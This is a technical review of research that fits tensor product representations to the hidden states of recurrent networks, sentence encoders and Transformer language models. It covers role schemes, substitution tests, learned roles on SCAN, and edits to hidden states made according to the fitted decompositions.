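To find out where the roles come from, McCoy and colleagues varied the architecture in 2018. A two-way encoder runs one GRU from left to right and another from right to left, each with 30 numbers, and joins their states. (They call this architecture bidirectional, but it need not use bidirectional roles.) A tree encoder receives a tree along with the list and combines the digits in the order that the tree prescribes. An algorithm builds the tree by repeatedly joining the smallest digit to its right-hand neighbour, so its shape depends on the digits themselves. Decoders came in the same three types, which gave nine combinations. For copying, the best schemes and their scores were:

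| Encoder | One-way decoder | Two-way decoder | Tree decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | bidirectional, 0.99 | bidirectional or Wickelroles, 0.40 | tree, 0.88 |
| Two-way | bidirectional, 0.92 | bidirectional, 0.18 | tree, 0.84 |
| Tree | bidirectional, 0.87 | Wickelroles, 0.57 | tree, 0.96 |

The best role scheme depends mostly on the decoder. With a tree decoder, tree roles fit the hidden states at 0.88 and left-to-right roles at only 0.05, even when the encoder reads strictly from left to right. This makes sense because the encoder gets feedback only through the decoder's errors, so training favours whatever code that decoder can unpack. The encoder has some influence too. Among networks with one-way decoders, tree roles scored 0.53 when the encoder was a tree and 0.25 when it was one-way.

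The method fails most clearly on networks with two-way decoders. When the encoder and decoder were both two-way, no role scheme scored above 0.18 on copying. These networks copied only 83% of the test lists correctly, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that they may never have learned a robust way to represent order. Alternatively, they might use a role scheme outside the six, or a code that is not a tensor product representation.

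Poor learning cannot fully explain the poor fits. Networks with a one-way encoder and a two-way decoder copied 95% of the lists correctly, but the best fit to them scored only 0.40. On reversing, networks with tree decoders were right on 92% to 97% of lists, but their best fits ranged from 0.39 to 0.61. The method may be part of the problem, at least for the two-way decoders. These compress the 60 numbers of the encoding to 30 before using them, so half of the directions that the decomposition model fits may not matter. Still, a network can evidently do a list task well even when none of the six schemes describes its states.

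### Letter lists and four architectures

In the 2026 experiments by McCoy and colleagues on lists of letters, the decoder had to stop by itself. An output counted as correct only if it ended with an end-of-list marker in the right place, so the encoding also had to represent the length of the list.

The study compared GRUs with three other architectures. A multi-layer perceptron receives all six positions at once and has no recurrence. A Transformer produces one vector for every letter, and its decoder can access all of them. Because each vector may then need to hold only one letter, McCoy and colleagues added a "bottleneck" Transformer, whose decoder can access only the vector at the first position. They trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and task (copying, reversing or interleaving) and fitted five role schemes to each network, for a total of 600 fits.

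Bidirectional roles fitted well in every combination. The lowest average was 97.3%, for bottleneck Transformers that reversed lists, and all others were above 99%. For the reversing GRUs, the worst of the ten fits scored 99.98%, or one wrong list in 5,000. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well on these GRUs, while left-to-right roles did poorly, as with digits.

The standard Transformers add little to this evidence because McCoy and colleagues fitted each Transformer vector with a single filler-role pair, which doesn't test whether a vector is a sum of several pairs. The perceptrons and bottleneck Transformers are more informative, since they encode the whole list in one vector, as a GRU does. The same formula describes a perceptron's encodings even though a perceptron has no old state to shift or preserve, so a good fit to a GRU is not evidence for any particular way of updating a hidden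 state.

### Could the model fit anything?

A decomposition model for digit lists has about 24,000 parameters, almost all of them in W, but that doesn't seem to be enough to fit every encoding. The model failed with two-way decoders, and its success on copying depended on the role scheme. Left-to-right roles scored 0.87 and right-to-left roles scored 0.11, although both schemes need the same number of parameters. All the scores come from lists that the decomposition model did not see in training, so it can't have succeeded by memorising encodings.

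Wickelroles have the most roles of any scheme. In the letter experiments they bring the model to about 41,000 parameters, against about 27,000 for bidirectional roles, yet bidirectional roles fit better in all twelve combinations of task and architecture. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Wickelroles cannot distinguish every pair of lists. For instance, A A B A A A and A A A B A A contain the same letters with the same neighbours. McCoy and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference, since Wickelroles fit some networks fairly well.

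On sorting, however, Wickelroles gave the best fit to the GRUs. Recording each letter's neighbours has no obvious use in sorting, so the extra parameters may have improved the fit. The number of roles may explain some of the smaller differences, but not the main results.

In 2018 McCoy and colleagues also tested which parts of the model the fit needs, using a network that reverses digit lists. They chose filler and role vectors whose sizes multiply to 60, so that the tensor product already had as many entries as the hidden state and they could leave W out:

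| Numbers per filler | Numbers per role | Score without W | Score with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The method fails completely without W. Training doesn't favour the formula's own coordinates, so this failure does less to undermine the case for tensor product structure than it might seem. But it does mean that all the evidence for that structure comes from the transformed version.

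In the column with W, six numbers per role are enough for a score of 0.99, but with five the score falls to 0.67. The theory of unbinding predicts this drop, because unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors. Lists of up to six digits have six right-to-left positions, and six role vectors can be linearly independent only if each has at least six numbers.

There is also a test that involves no fitting at all. If the encodings are sums of filler-role terms, simple arithmetic on them should produce the encodings of other lists. Under left-to-right roles,

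```
E(4, 6, 2) - E(4, 6) = E(3, 9, 2) - E(3, 9)
```

because both sides reduce to the term for 2 in third place. Under right-to-left roles this equation fails, but the following one holds:

```
E(4, 6, 2) - E(6, 2) = E(4, 3, 9) - E(3, 9)
```

On their web page, McCoy and colleagues compute one encoding in such an equation from the other three and feed the result to the copying network's decoder. Equations that hold under all the positional schemes always worked. Those specific to left-to-right roles worked less reliably, and those specific to right-to-left roles worked least reliably. The fits give the same ranking. This evidence is weaker than the fits because the page reports no success rates and covers only one network, but the test fits no parameters that could have hidden a mismatch.

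### Sums of pairs and bound pairs

A good fit can still be misleading about binding, because W may map every filler-role pair to its own arbitrary vector. This was possible in the 2018 fits because, with 20 numbers per filler and per role, the ten digit vectors could be linearly independent, and so could the six role vectors of a one-directional scheme.

McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2026 with encoders whose structure they knew. One encoder gave every letter-position pair its own random vector and represented a list as the sum of the vectors for its pairs. The researchers froze this encoder and trained only a decoder, which learned to copy lists with over 99% accuracy. The decomposition model fitted the encoder well, although the encoder contained no binding.

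Withholding some filler-role pairs from the fit distinguishes a code that binds fillers to roles systematically from one that gives each pair an unrelated vector. Suppose the decomposition model is trained on no lists with C in third place. It can still learn a vector for C from lists with C elsewhere, and a vector for third place from lists with other letters there. If the network binds systematically, the tensor product of these two vectors should give the right term for C in third place. If every pair has an unrelated vector, the missing one can't be inferred from the training data. The model failed completely at this test on the encoder with random pair vectors and succeeded on an encoder built as a tensor product representation.

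For the trained networks, McCoy and colleagues withheld six letters from one position each: A from first place, B from second, and so on to F from sixth. They also withheld the matching positions counted from the right, so that a bidirectional role could not supply the withheld information. The test lists had six letters and contained up to four withheld letter-position pairs. Their baseline was a hypothetical model that places all familiar letters correctly and puts the n remaining letters into the n empty places at random. Its probability of being right is 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two withheld pairs and 1/24 for four.

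The ordinary fitting procedure turned out to be a poor guide here, because it is free to learn unrelated vectors for the pairs. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes unused dimensions of the filler and role vectors to zero. They set its strength using the pairs with B and E and kept the other four letters for the final test. On lists with both B and E in withheld positions, the scores for GRUs were:

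| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Reversing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Interleaving | 0.70 | 0.88 |

All of these exceeded the baseline of 0.5, even without the penalty. In the final test, the GRUs again averaged well above the baseline for the larger numbers of withheld pairs. Across the architectures, some results varied widely between networks.

The older digit experiments support the same conclusion. In the table of vector sizes, three numbers per digit were enough for a score of 0.82. Ten digits cannot have independent vectors in three dimensions, so the model had to use one small code for the digits and transform it differently for each position. It would be unlikely to score that high if the network's codes for the same digit in different positions were unrelated.

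The letters in these tests were new only to the decomposition model. The GRUs had processed C in third place many times during training. The results therefore show that a network's codes for familiar pairs of letter and position follow a common pattern, but not whether a network trained without C in third place would extend the pattern to it. McCoy and colleagues point out that neural networks often fail to generalise in this way, and suggest that training may shape only the codes for combinations that occur in the training data.

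### The choice of scheme and the missing encoder

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues wrote in *Tensor Product Decomposition Networks* (2020) that a close fit would suggest that the network implements the same type of representation as the fitted model. The 2026 paper is more cautious. A successful fit shows that the scheme contains all the information about the list that the decoder needs, but the scheme may contain more information than the network does. For example, bidirectional roles would contain more information than a network that counts only from the left.

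Finding the scheme a network actually uses would require removing role distinctions from a successful model until the score dropped. McCoy and colleagues don't try this because they only want to know whether some tensor product representation fits. For the reversing GRUs, the existing results almost answer the question, since the six right-to-left roles do almost as well as the 21 bidirectional ones. For the copying GRUs, merging the roles that share a left-hand count lowers accuracy by about 12 points, so these networks use at least some of the extra distinctions.

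The binding operation is equally uncertain. For one reversing network, McCoy and colleagues replaced the tensor product with an elementwise product of filler and role vectors of 60 numbers each. With right-to-left roles, this scored 0.992, against 0.993 for the tensor product, with about a fifth of the parameters. A GRU's gates also compute elementwise products, which suggests that the network might bind fillers to roles this way. But vectors of 60 numbers are long enough to give each of the 60 digit-position pairs its own entry, so this fit, too, could treat each pair as an atom. With vectors of 20 numbers, the score dropped to 0.617.

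The researcher also has to think of the scheme. If every candidate fails, as with the two-way decoders, the network may lack tensor product structure, or the researcher may not have tried the right scheme. Soulos and colleagues (2020) reduced this reliance on the researcher by letting the model learn its own roles. McCoy and colleagues chose their schemes in advance because they wanted to study how a network represents positions without also having to discover which positions it represents.

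The substitution test removes the encoder from the network, so it doesn't show how the GRU computes its vectors. McCoy and colleagues leave that to future work, along with how the decoder processes the vectors and how their structure arises during training.

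## Networks trained on natural text

A network that copies or reverses random digits has to store their order, because the order can't be inferred from the digits themselves. But most people could tell from the words "dog", "bone" and "ate" alone that the dog ate the bone, so a network trained on sentences might do well with little or no record of word order. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues fitted their decomposition model to four networks trained on ordinary sentences, and found that bag-of-words roles, which ignore word order, described the networks nearly as well as structured roles did.

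### Four sentence encoders

Each of the four networks turns a sentence into a single vector. McCoy and colleagues downloaded them ready-trained:

| Encoder | Architecture | Size of encoding | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | two-way LSTM | 4,096 | sentence inference |
| Skip-thought | one-way LSTM | 2,400 | predicting a neighbouring sentence |
| Stanford sentiment model | tree-based network | 25 | rating the sentiment of film reviews |
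| SPINN | tree-based LSTM | 300 | sentence inference |

The inference task comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Each item is a pair of sentences, and the network must classify the first (the premise) as entailing the second, contradicting it, or doing neither.

The fillers were words rather than digits, and the decomposition model did poorly when it had to learn a vector for each word from scratch. McCoy and colleagues therefore used each encoder's own word vectors, and the model learned the role vectors, the final map and one matrix to adjust the word vectors. They fitted it to the encodings of all SNLI premises. They left out Wickelroles because the number of possible neighbour pairs grows with the square of the vocabulary.

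They also used short role vectors, with 20 numbers for the sentiment model, 10 for InferSent and Skip-thought, and 5 for SPINN. Vectors of 40 or 60 numbers did noticeably worse in preliminary tests. With 5 numbers per role, at most five roles can be linearly independent, so exact unbinding is impossible for most longer sentences. Even a good fit would therefore be a tensor product representation that can be unbound less exactly than those in the digit networks.

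### How well a bag of words fits

McCoy and colleagues divided each fit's mean squared error by the error of a fit to random vectors, so that they could compare encoders. Lower is better:

| Role scheme | InferSent | Skip-thought | Sentiment model | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Right-to-left | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Bidirectional | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
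| Tree | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

With bag-of-words roles, the formula amounts to adding the word vectors and applying one fixed map to the sum. On InferSent, these roles do only 0.03 worse than the best structured scheme. Differences of about 0.02 are too small to interpret because they can arise from the fitting alone. Bidirectional roles came out 0.02 worse than bag-of-words roles on Skip-thought, even though any scheme could match the bag of words by giving all its roles the same vector.

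The sentiment model is the clearest exception, with an error of 0.17 for tree roles and at least 0.24 for the other roles. Tree roles could fit it best even if it doesn't keep track of grammar, because they record how deep each word is in the tree. A tree-based network processes a word once for every level between it and the root, so deeper words may contribute less to the final representation.

Mean squared error also doesn't show whether the missing part matters. None of these encoders comes with a decoder that reproduces the sentence, so McCoy and colleagues couldn't measure substitution accuracy. Instead, they trained classifiers on the real encodings for four tasks: sentiment rating, paraphrase detection, sentence similarity, and natural language inference (SNLI). They then froze the classifiers, fed them the fitted vectors, and measured how often the answers stayed the same or, for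 similarity, how well the scores correlated.

Averaged over the first three tasks, the bag of words came within 0.02 of the best structured scheme for three encoders, and it was the best scheme for Skip-thought. Not all of this agreement is informative. For the sentiment model, the paraphrase classifier gave the same answer as it did on the real encodings at least 98% of the time under every scheme. But its accuracy on the real encodings was 0.66, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.80. A classifier that called every pair a paraphrase would get almost exactly those scores, and its answers would be the same for any vectors.

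SNLI separated the schemes better. Guessing would give an agreement of about 0.33:

| Role scheme | InferSent | Skip-thought | Sentiment model | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Right-to-left | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Bidirectional | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

SPINN's encodings contain something that a bag of words misses and the SNLI classifier uses, but this does not show how much the task needs it. McCoy and colleagues tested the fitted vectors with both the original, frozen classifier and new classifiers trained directly on those vectors. Accuracy on SNLI with the frozen classifier was 0.69 for tree roles and 0.54 for the bag of words, and new classifiers raised these to 0.73 and 0.71. The bag-of-words vectors therefore held nearly as much useful information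 as the tree-role vectors, but in a form that the frozen classifier could not use well. Neither fit matched the real encodings, which scored 0.79.

The schemes performed similarly on Skip-thought, but all of them did badly. Agreement on SNLI was close to chance, and on the similarity task, scores from the fitted vectors had a slight negative correlation with the original scores. McCoy and colleagues could not explain why this encoder did so much worse than the others.

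These results concern only the form of the encodings. Because the classifiers were not part of the original networks, even perfect agreement would not show that those networks relied on fillers and roles.

### Analogies that tell role schemes apart

Fits to whole sentences can hide small effects of word order behind large effects of vocabulary. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested the same kind of equation as for digit lists on short, closely matched sentences. Their example of such an analogy is

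```
I see now - I see = you know now - you know
```

where each phrase stands for its encoding. Write now:2 for the term that binds "now" to position 2, counting from zero. Under left-to-right roles, the terms for the first two words cancel, so both sides reduce to now:2 and the analogy holds. Under right-to-left roles, adding "now" at the end moves every earlier word to a new role, so those words no longer cancel:

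```
(I:2 + see:1 + now:0) - (I:1 + see:0)
      =  now:0 + (I:2 - I:1) + (see:1 - see:0)

(you:2 + know:1 + now:0) - (you:1 + know:0)
      =  now:0 + (you:2 - you:1) + (know:1 - know:0)
```

The two sides are equal only if shifting "I see" by one place changes the encoding exactly as shifting "you know" does, and nothing in the formula makes that likely. A bag-of-words encoding also passes the test, because it ignores word order and both sides reduce to "now".

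For each scheme, McCoy and colleagues measured the distance between the two sides of the analogies that should hold under it. They divided this by the average distance between encodings in the set:

| Role scheme | InferSent | Skip-thought | Sentiment model | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Right-to-left | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Bidirectional | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
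| Tree | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

A distance of 0 would mean that the analogies hold exactly, and four unrelated vectors would give about 1.4. The distances for all the encoders are well below 1.4 but above 0, so their vectors are related but don't follow any scheme exactly.

McCoy and colleagues interpret the low distances in the bidirectional row as a sign of bidirectional roles or, for the sentiment model, of either tree or bidirectional roles. This interpretation is stronger than the evidence supports. If the terms of an analogy cancel when each role records both the left and the right count, they still cancel if the roles omit one or both counts. Analogies that hold under bidirectional roles therefore also hold under left-to-right, right-to-left and bag-of-words roles, so any of these schemes would produce low distances in that row.

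The bag-of-words row is better evidence that word order affects these encodings. An encoder that only added up word vectors would score 0 there, while the real ones score between 0.34 and 0.56, their worst results. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the encoders have a weak notion of structure, which the bag-of-words part mostly masks. On this account, the results of the two kinds of test are consistent, because most of the difference between two encodings in a large collection of varied sentences comes from the words, while the analogies hold the words nearly constant.

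### Why the structure might look weak

The encoders may have had little reason to learn word order. McCoy and colleagues point to a 2016 model by Parikh and colleagues that reached high accuracy on SNLI while ignoring word order, and SPINN's results with new classifiers suggest the same. A bag of words also fitted the sorting networks about as well as anything else did, which shows that a recurrent network can discard order when its task allows.

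This is the most plausible account of InferSent and SPINN, but it cannot fully explain even these two. Both were trained on SNLI, yet replacing structured roles with a bag of words reduced agreement three times as much for SPINN as for InferSent. The account does not explain Skip-thought, since a network that had discarded word order should be easy to fit with a bag of words. A direct test would train the same encoders on a task that needs word order, such as reproducing the sentence, and fit them again. The 2018 experiments used only encoders that were already trained.

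Alternatively, the encoders may have a robust role scheme that was not among the five tested. Only tree roles fitted the digit networks with tree decoders well, so testing only other schemes on those networks would have been misleading. Many schemes are possible for sentences, and they might include roles such as "subject" and "object", or a mixture of grammar and position. The fillers are also less certain than they were for digits, because a word like "bank" means different things in different sentences, and the decomposition model gave each word one vector regardless of context.

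The third possibility, which McCoy and colleagues leave open, is that the encodings contain plenty of structure in a form that no tensor product representation captures. As with the two-way decoders, a poor fit could also mean that the right role scheme was not tested. Either explanation could account for Skip-thought's normalised error, which was at least 0.42 under every scheme tested.

### Transformer language models

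In 2026, McCoy and colleagues got much stronger results from Transformer language models. They took the vector that each of seven models computes for the full stop after a list or sentence, and trained a separate network to reproduce the preceding text from it. They then gave that network fitted vectors. It made no mistakes with either kind of vector on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", where a bag of words would fail because it doesn't record word order. On sentences with more varied grammar, bidirectional roles did much better than syntactic ones, and the fitted vectors even gave better results than the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weights model from OpenAI, accuracy was 0.96 with the fitted vectors and 0.71 with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues think that the real vectors have this structure plus noise, which the fitting removes.

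The separate network might have used structure that the language model itself ignores, so they also ran GPT-OSS with substitute representations in place of its vectors for the variable part of the input at every layer. The six tasks covered arithmetic, syllogisms, computer code and rewriting sentences. The most successful scheme used roles specific to each task, such as "adjective of the subject", and let each token's vector contain the earlier tokens too. On every task, this scheme kept average accuracy within 2.36 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy.

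These results can't settle the question for recurrent networks, because the only ones in the 2026 study were GRUs trained on letter lists. Unlike a Transformer, a recurrent network must keep everything it will need later in one state that it repeatedly overwrites, so findings about Transformers may not apply to it. We also can't attribute the contrast with the 2018 results to architecture, because the language models were trained on a different task and far more text, and the 2026 tests required information about word order, which most of the 2018 classifiers didn't need.

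### Modern recurrent language models

The obvious next step is to decompose a recurrent language model trained on large amounts of text. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such study, either for recurrent networks in the narrow sense or for state-space models, a newer family that also carries a state from one token to the next.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted tensor product representations to simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with an average substitution accuracy of 99.97%, but these networks only copied or reversed sequences of six symbols. For sentences, they used Transformers. The fits explained over 90% of the variance in models built to produce sentence encodings, the nearest modern counterparts of InferSent, and over 60% in language models. Every sentence followed the template "the [subject] will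 [verb] the [object]", so a word's grammatical role always coincided with its position, and the fits cannot show which of the two the models encode.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, examined three generations of Mamba, a state-space language model, using readouts that recover the intermediate concepts a task requires. In Mamba-2, a readout of the recurrent state alone recovered these concepts better than two standard readouts of the residual stream (the vector passed from layer to layer) on all six families of tasks. Editing the state alone could also steer which concepts the model put into words. The recurrent state of a modern language model therefore holds usable content. However, recovering a concept doesn't show whether the state binds it to a role, because a state that stored concepts without roles could pass the same test.

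## Editing hidden states according to the decomposition

A good fit shows that a decoder can work with a tensor product representation, but not that it relies on one when it receives the network's own hidden state, because that state never exactly equals the fitted formula. Suppose a GRU stored each list twice, once as a sum of filler-role terms and once in a form that the formula misses, and its decoder normally used the second record. Substitution would remove that record, and the decoder might then use the first instead. The test would succeed even though the decoder doesn't normally use the filler-role sum.

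A state intervention can bring the two records into conflict, by changing one and leaving the other alone.

### Subtracting one binding and adding another

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, introduced the most direct version, the swap of one fitted filler-role term for another, under the name of constituent surgery. With the fillers (1, 2) for the digit 3 and (3, 1) for 7, and the roles (1, 0) and (1, 1), changing the list [3, 7] into [3, 3] looks like this:

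```
 [3, 7]    -   f_7 ⊗ r_2   +   f_3 ⊗ r_2   =   [3, 3]

 [4 3]           [3 3]           [1 1]         [2 1]
 [3 1]     -     [1 1]     +     [2 2]     =   [4 2]
```

All four numbers change, although only one digit does. The edit therefore doesn't require each digit to have its own part of the vector.

In a trained network, the edited state also contains whatever the formula failed to capture. Write t(Z, third) for the fitted vector of Z in third place, and TPR(Q M Z) for the fitted encoding of the whole list. Then

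```
E(Q M Z) - t(Z, third) + t(U, third)
     =  TPR(Q M U)  +  [ E(Q M Z) - TPR(Q M Z) ]
```

The substitution test feeds the decoder only TPR(Q M U), whereas the edit also includes the bracketed term left over from the old list. If this term held a second record that the decoder used instead of the filler-role terms, a copying network would still output Z or produce an error. If the network outputs Q M U, the filler-role terms determined the output despite the leftover term.

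### Swapping values between two inputs

An interchange intervention takes the new value from a run on a second input instead of from a formula. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies part of the internal state from the source run into the base run, and compares the output with a hypothesis's prediction. If that part holds the third letter, a network that reproduces its input list should output the base list with the source's third letter. Activation patching is the broader practice of copying activations from one run to another.

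Copying the whole encoding in an encoder-decoder GRU would be pointless, because the decoder would output the source list. The right part to copy is hard to find because a single letter can affect every number in the vector, as the small example shows, so copying individual numbers may not isolate that letter.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace in which to make the swap. Let Q be a matrix whose k columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The edited state is

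```
h' = h_base + Q Qᵀ (h_source - h_base)
```

which replaces the base state's component in the subspace with the source state's component and keeps everything else. Training adjusts Q, with the network frozen, until the outputs after a swap match the predicted ones as often as possible.

If the state is a tensor product representation, changing the letter in third position moves the state along certain directions. This swap isolates the third position exactly only if those directions are orthogonal to the corresponding directions for every other position. Otherwise, the projection also picks up some of the difference between the letters in other positions. Constituent surgery doesn't require the directions to be orthogonal.

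The two methods also have different training objectives. McCoy and colleagues point out that DAS directly optimises the success of the interventions, while the decomposition model learns only to match hidden states, so successful edits are a further consequence of the hypothesis and therefore a riskier prediction. Because DAS searches for any subspace that makes the edits work, it can also find one that the network doesn't normally use.

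### A decomposition model that learns its roles

For tasks more complex than list manipulation, the right role scheme may be hard to identify. Soulos and colleagues therefore built ROLE (Role Learner), a decomposition model that receives only the input sequences and the network's encodings of them.

ROLE starts with 50 arbitrary role vectors. An auxiliary LSTM reads the input in both directions and gives each word 50 weights that sum to 1. The word's role is the average of the role vectors under these weights. ROLE binds each word's role to its filler vector, sums the bindings and applies an affine map, as in an ordinary decomposition. Training adjusts the fillers, the roles, the map and the auxiliary LSTM together to reduce the squared distance between ROLE's output and the real encodings.

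Without a constraint, such a model could mix all 50 roles for every word, so the training objective includes a penalty that favours discrete roles. One of its terms sums a(1 - a) over all the weights a. A word that splits its weight evenly between two roles adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to this sum, while a word with a single role adds 0. Another term penalises assigning the same role to two words in the same input. These penalties apply to ROLE and not to the network under study, whose training did not favour discrete roles.

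### Learned roles for SCAN commands

Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to a GRU trained on SCAN, a set of 20,910 artificial commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed to test generalisation. The task is to translate each command into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump", and "A after B" means doing B before A. The encoder had a hidden state of 100 numbers, and the decoder received only the encoder's final state. The network translated 98.47% of the test commands correctly.

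ROLE fitted this network far better than any hand-made scheme did. The substitution accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

| Role scheme | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, weighted average of roles | 94.8% |
| Learned, one role per word, refitted | 92.4% |
| Learned, one role per word, not refitted | 81.7% |
| Wickelroles | 44.0% |
| Bidirectional | 10.7% |
| Right-to-left | 7.0% |
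| Left-to-right | 6.7% |
| Bag-of-words | 4.5% |
| Tree | 4.3% |

The score of 94.8% is the least convincing of the three learned results because the auxiliary LSTM reads the whole command, so the 50 weights for one word could contain information about all the others. The test in the second row removes most of that information. Soulos and colleagues assigned each word its highest-weighted role, then trained an ordinary decomposition model with those roles as fixed labels. The assignments used only 16 of ROLE's 50 roles, and the score was still 92.4%.

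To find out what the 16 roles meant, Soulos and colleagues wrote rules by hand that predict which role ROLE will assign. They looked only at the training commands, but the rules worked equally well on the test commands, and reproduced the roles of every word in 98.7% of all commands. For "jump around left after walk thrice", the rules give:

| Word | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| jump | 11 | first word before "after" |
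| around | 36 | second-to-last word before "after" |
| left | 8 | last word before "after" |
| after | 17 | no other word has role 17 |
| walk | 4 | second-to-last word of the command |
| thrice | 46 | last word of the command |

Some roles have an obvious use. Role 17 occurs in every command with "after" and in no others, and role 30 belongs only to the word "and". A decoder could use them to tell whether there are two subcommands and which to carry out first. "Twice" and "thrice" can occur only as the last word of a subcommand, so a decoder could check the role for that position to tell whether to repeat the action.

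Other rules are much less natural. There are 47 conditions, and some depend on the specific words in the command. In "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", the word "jump" has role 10 and "opposite" has role 17. If "thrice" becomes "twice", the two words swap roles. Soulos and colleagues suggest that this convoluted scheme might explain why networks of this kind fail badly on SCAN commands that differ systematically from their training data. They also note that 47 conditions are few for a collection of 151,688 words in context, so the scheme still abstracts over a great deal.

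The fit leaves the binding question open, however. SCAN has only 13 words, and ROLE represented each filler with a 100-dimensional vector and each role with a 50-dimensional one. Both sets of vectors could therefore be linearly independent, and the affine map could then give every word-role pair an unrelated vector. Soulos and colleagues did not withhold any pairs to test whether this happened.

ROLE can also test whether the sentence encoders use a role scheme that nobody had tried. With learned roles, the error on InferSent was only 7% lower than with a bag of words, and on Skip-thought it was 5% higher. Soulos and colleagues found no evidence of compositional structure in any of the four encoders. That conclusion seems too strong for SPINN, because learned roles reduced its error by about a fifth. For the sentiment model the reduction was about 40%, but ordinary tree roles achieved almost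 as much.

### Replacing the words of a command

Soulos and colleagues used the fillers, roles and rules to edit the GRU's encodings. For example, to turn "jump opposite left" into "jump around left", they subtracted the vector for "opposite" in its role and added the one for "around". If this change gave other words new roles under the rules, they replaced the vectors for those words too.

They then applied several replacements in a row to the same state. In one example, they started from "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" and replaced "run" with "look", then "jump" with "walk", "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice", and "opposite" with "around". The decoder gave the correct actions after each replacement. Across the test, accuracy remained high even after many replacements, and the standard deviation over three runs was below one percentage point at each number of replacements.

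Long sequences of edits are a demanding test. After five edits, the filler-role terms encode a command that shares only three words with the original, while the leftover still comes from the original. If the decoder had relied heavily on the leftover, its outputs should have drifted back towards the original command or broken down. Small errors in the fitted vectors could also have accumulated over the five edits.

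However, the edits only exchanged words of the same grammatical category. Soulos and colleagues never replaced "and" or "after", because that would change the roles of many other words at once. The experiment therefore shows that the decoder responds to individual words in their roles, but it provides little evidence about whether a researcher could turn one type of command into another.

### Edits to letter lists and language models

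In 2026, McCoy and colleagues applied constituent surgery to the GRUs that copied, reversed or interleaved letters. They also edited the perceptrons and bottleneck Transformers. They did not edit the standard Transformers, because each vector there holds only one filler-role pair, and replacing it would replace the whole vector. All the edits used the bidirectional fits, and accuracy was close to perfect for every edited architecture and task.

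For these GRUs, the result largely follows from the fits, which already had an average substitution accuracy above 99%. The edits also showed that the leftover did not interfere. They only replaced the letter in a role, and never moved a letter to a different role. The result may not hold for every GRU, since linear edits fail in some small ones.

McCoy and colleagues also edited the vectors that seven language models compute for a full stop, to replace one word in the encoded list or sentence. The separate network trained to reproduce the text from these vectors output the altered text almost as reliably as the original. As with the fits, this shows only what the separate network uses.

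The edits to GPT-OSS avoid this problem because the language model produces the output itself. Across 31 types of edit, it gave the predicted answer 90.3% of the time on average. Changing the 3 in "-2 + 3 * -4" to an 8 should change the answer from -14 to -34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time.

Other edits kept the fillers and changed the roles. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted "polite" as the object's adjective and added it as the subject's adjective. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8%, and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%.

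GPT-OSS has one vector per token at each layer, and the full edits in these experiments changed every vector that should contain the affected pair. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors of the target words, filler changes still worked almost as well, but role changes worked much less often. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread across tokens. An encoder-decoder GRU has only one vector to edit, so these results are evidence that networks can rely on roles, but not that the GRUs do so in the same way.

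### What the formula predicts for other methods

Constituent surgery is one of several established ways to read or change hidden states. Zhang and McCoy showed that three of the others should work if the states are tensor product representations, and that the fitted formula can supply the vectors or weights they need. (They also treated sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a small number of active features, but only on Transformer models.)

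Their simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs had 256 hidden units and a vocabulary of 20, and they copied or reversed the six-item test lists without errors. The fitted formula explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the encodings. The reversing RNN had the lowest value but still had perfect substitution accuracy, so the decoder did not need the unexplained 17%.

Every list had six items, so "first from the left" always meant the same as "sixth from the right", and these experiments can't show whether a network encodes positions from the left or from the right. Left-to-right roles scored 99.96% for the reversing GRU here, although they had scored 0.06 on lists of varying length in 2018.

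**Additive analogies.** Take four lists in which the same replacement separates two pairs:

```
E(2 1 7) - E(3 1 0) + E(3 5 0) = E(2 5 7)
```

Under the formula, the terms for 3 in first place and 0 in third place cancel, as does the constant b. What remains is

```
E(2 5 7) = E(2 1 7) + W( (f_5 - f_1) ⊗ r_2 )
```

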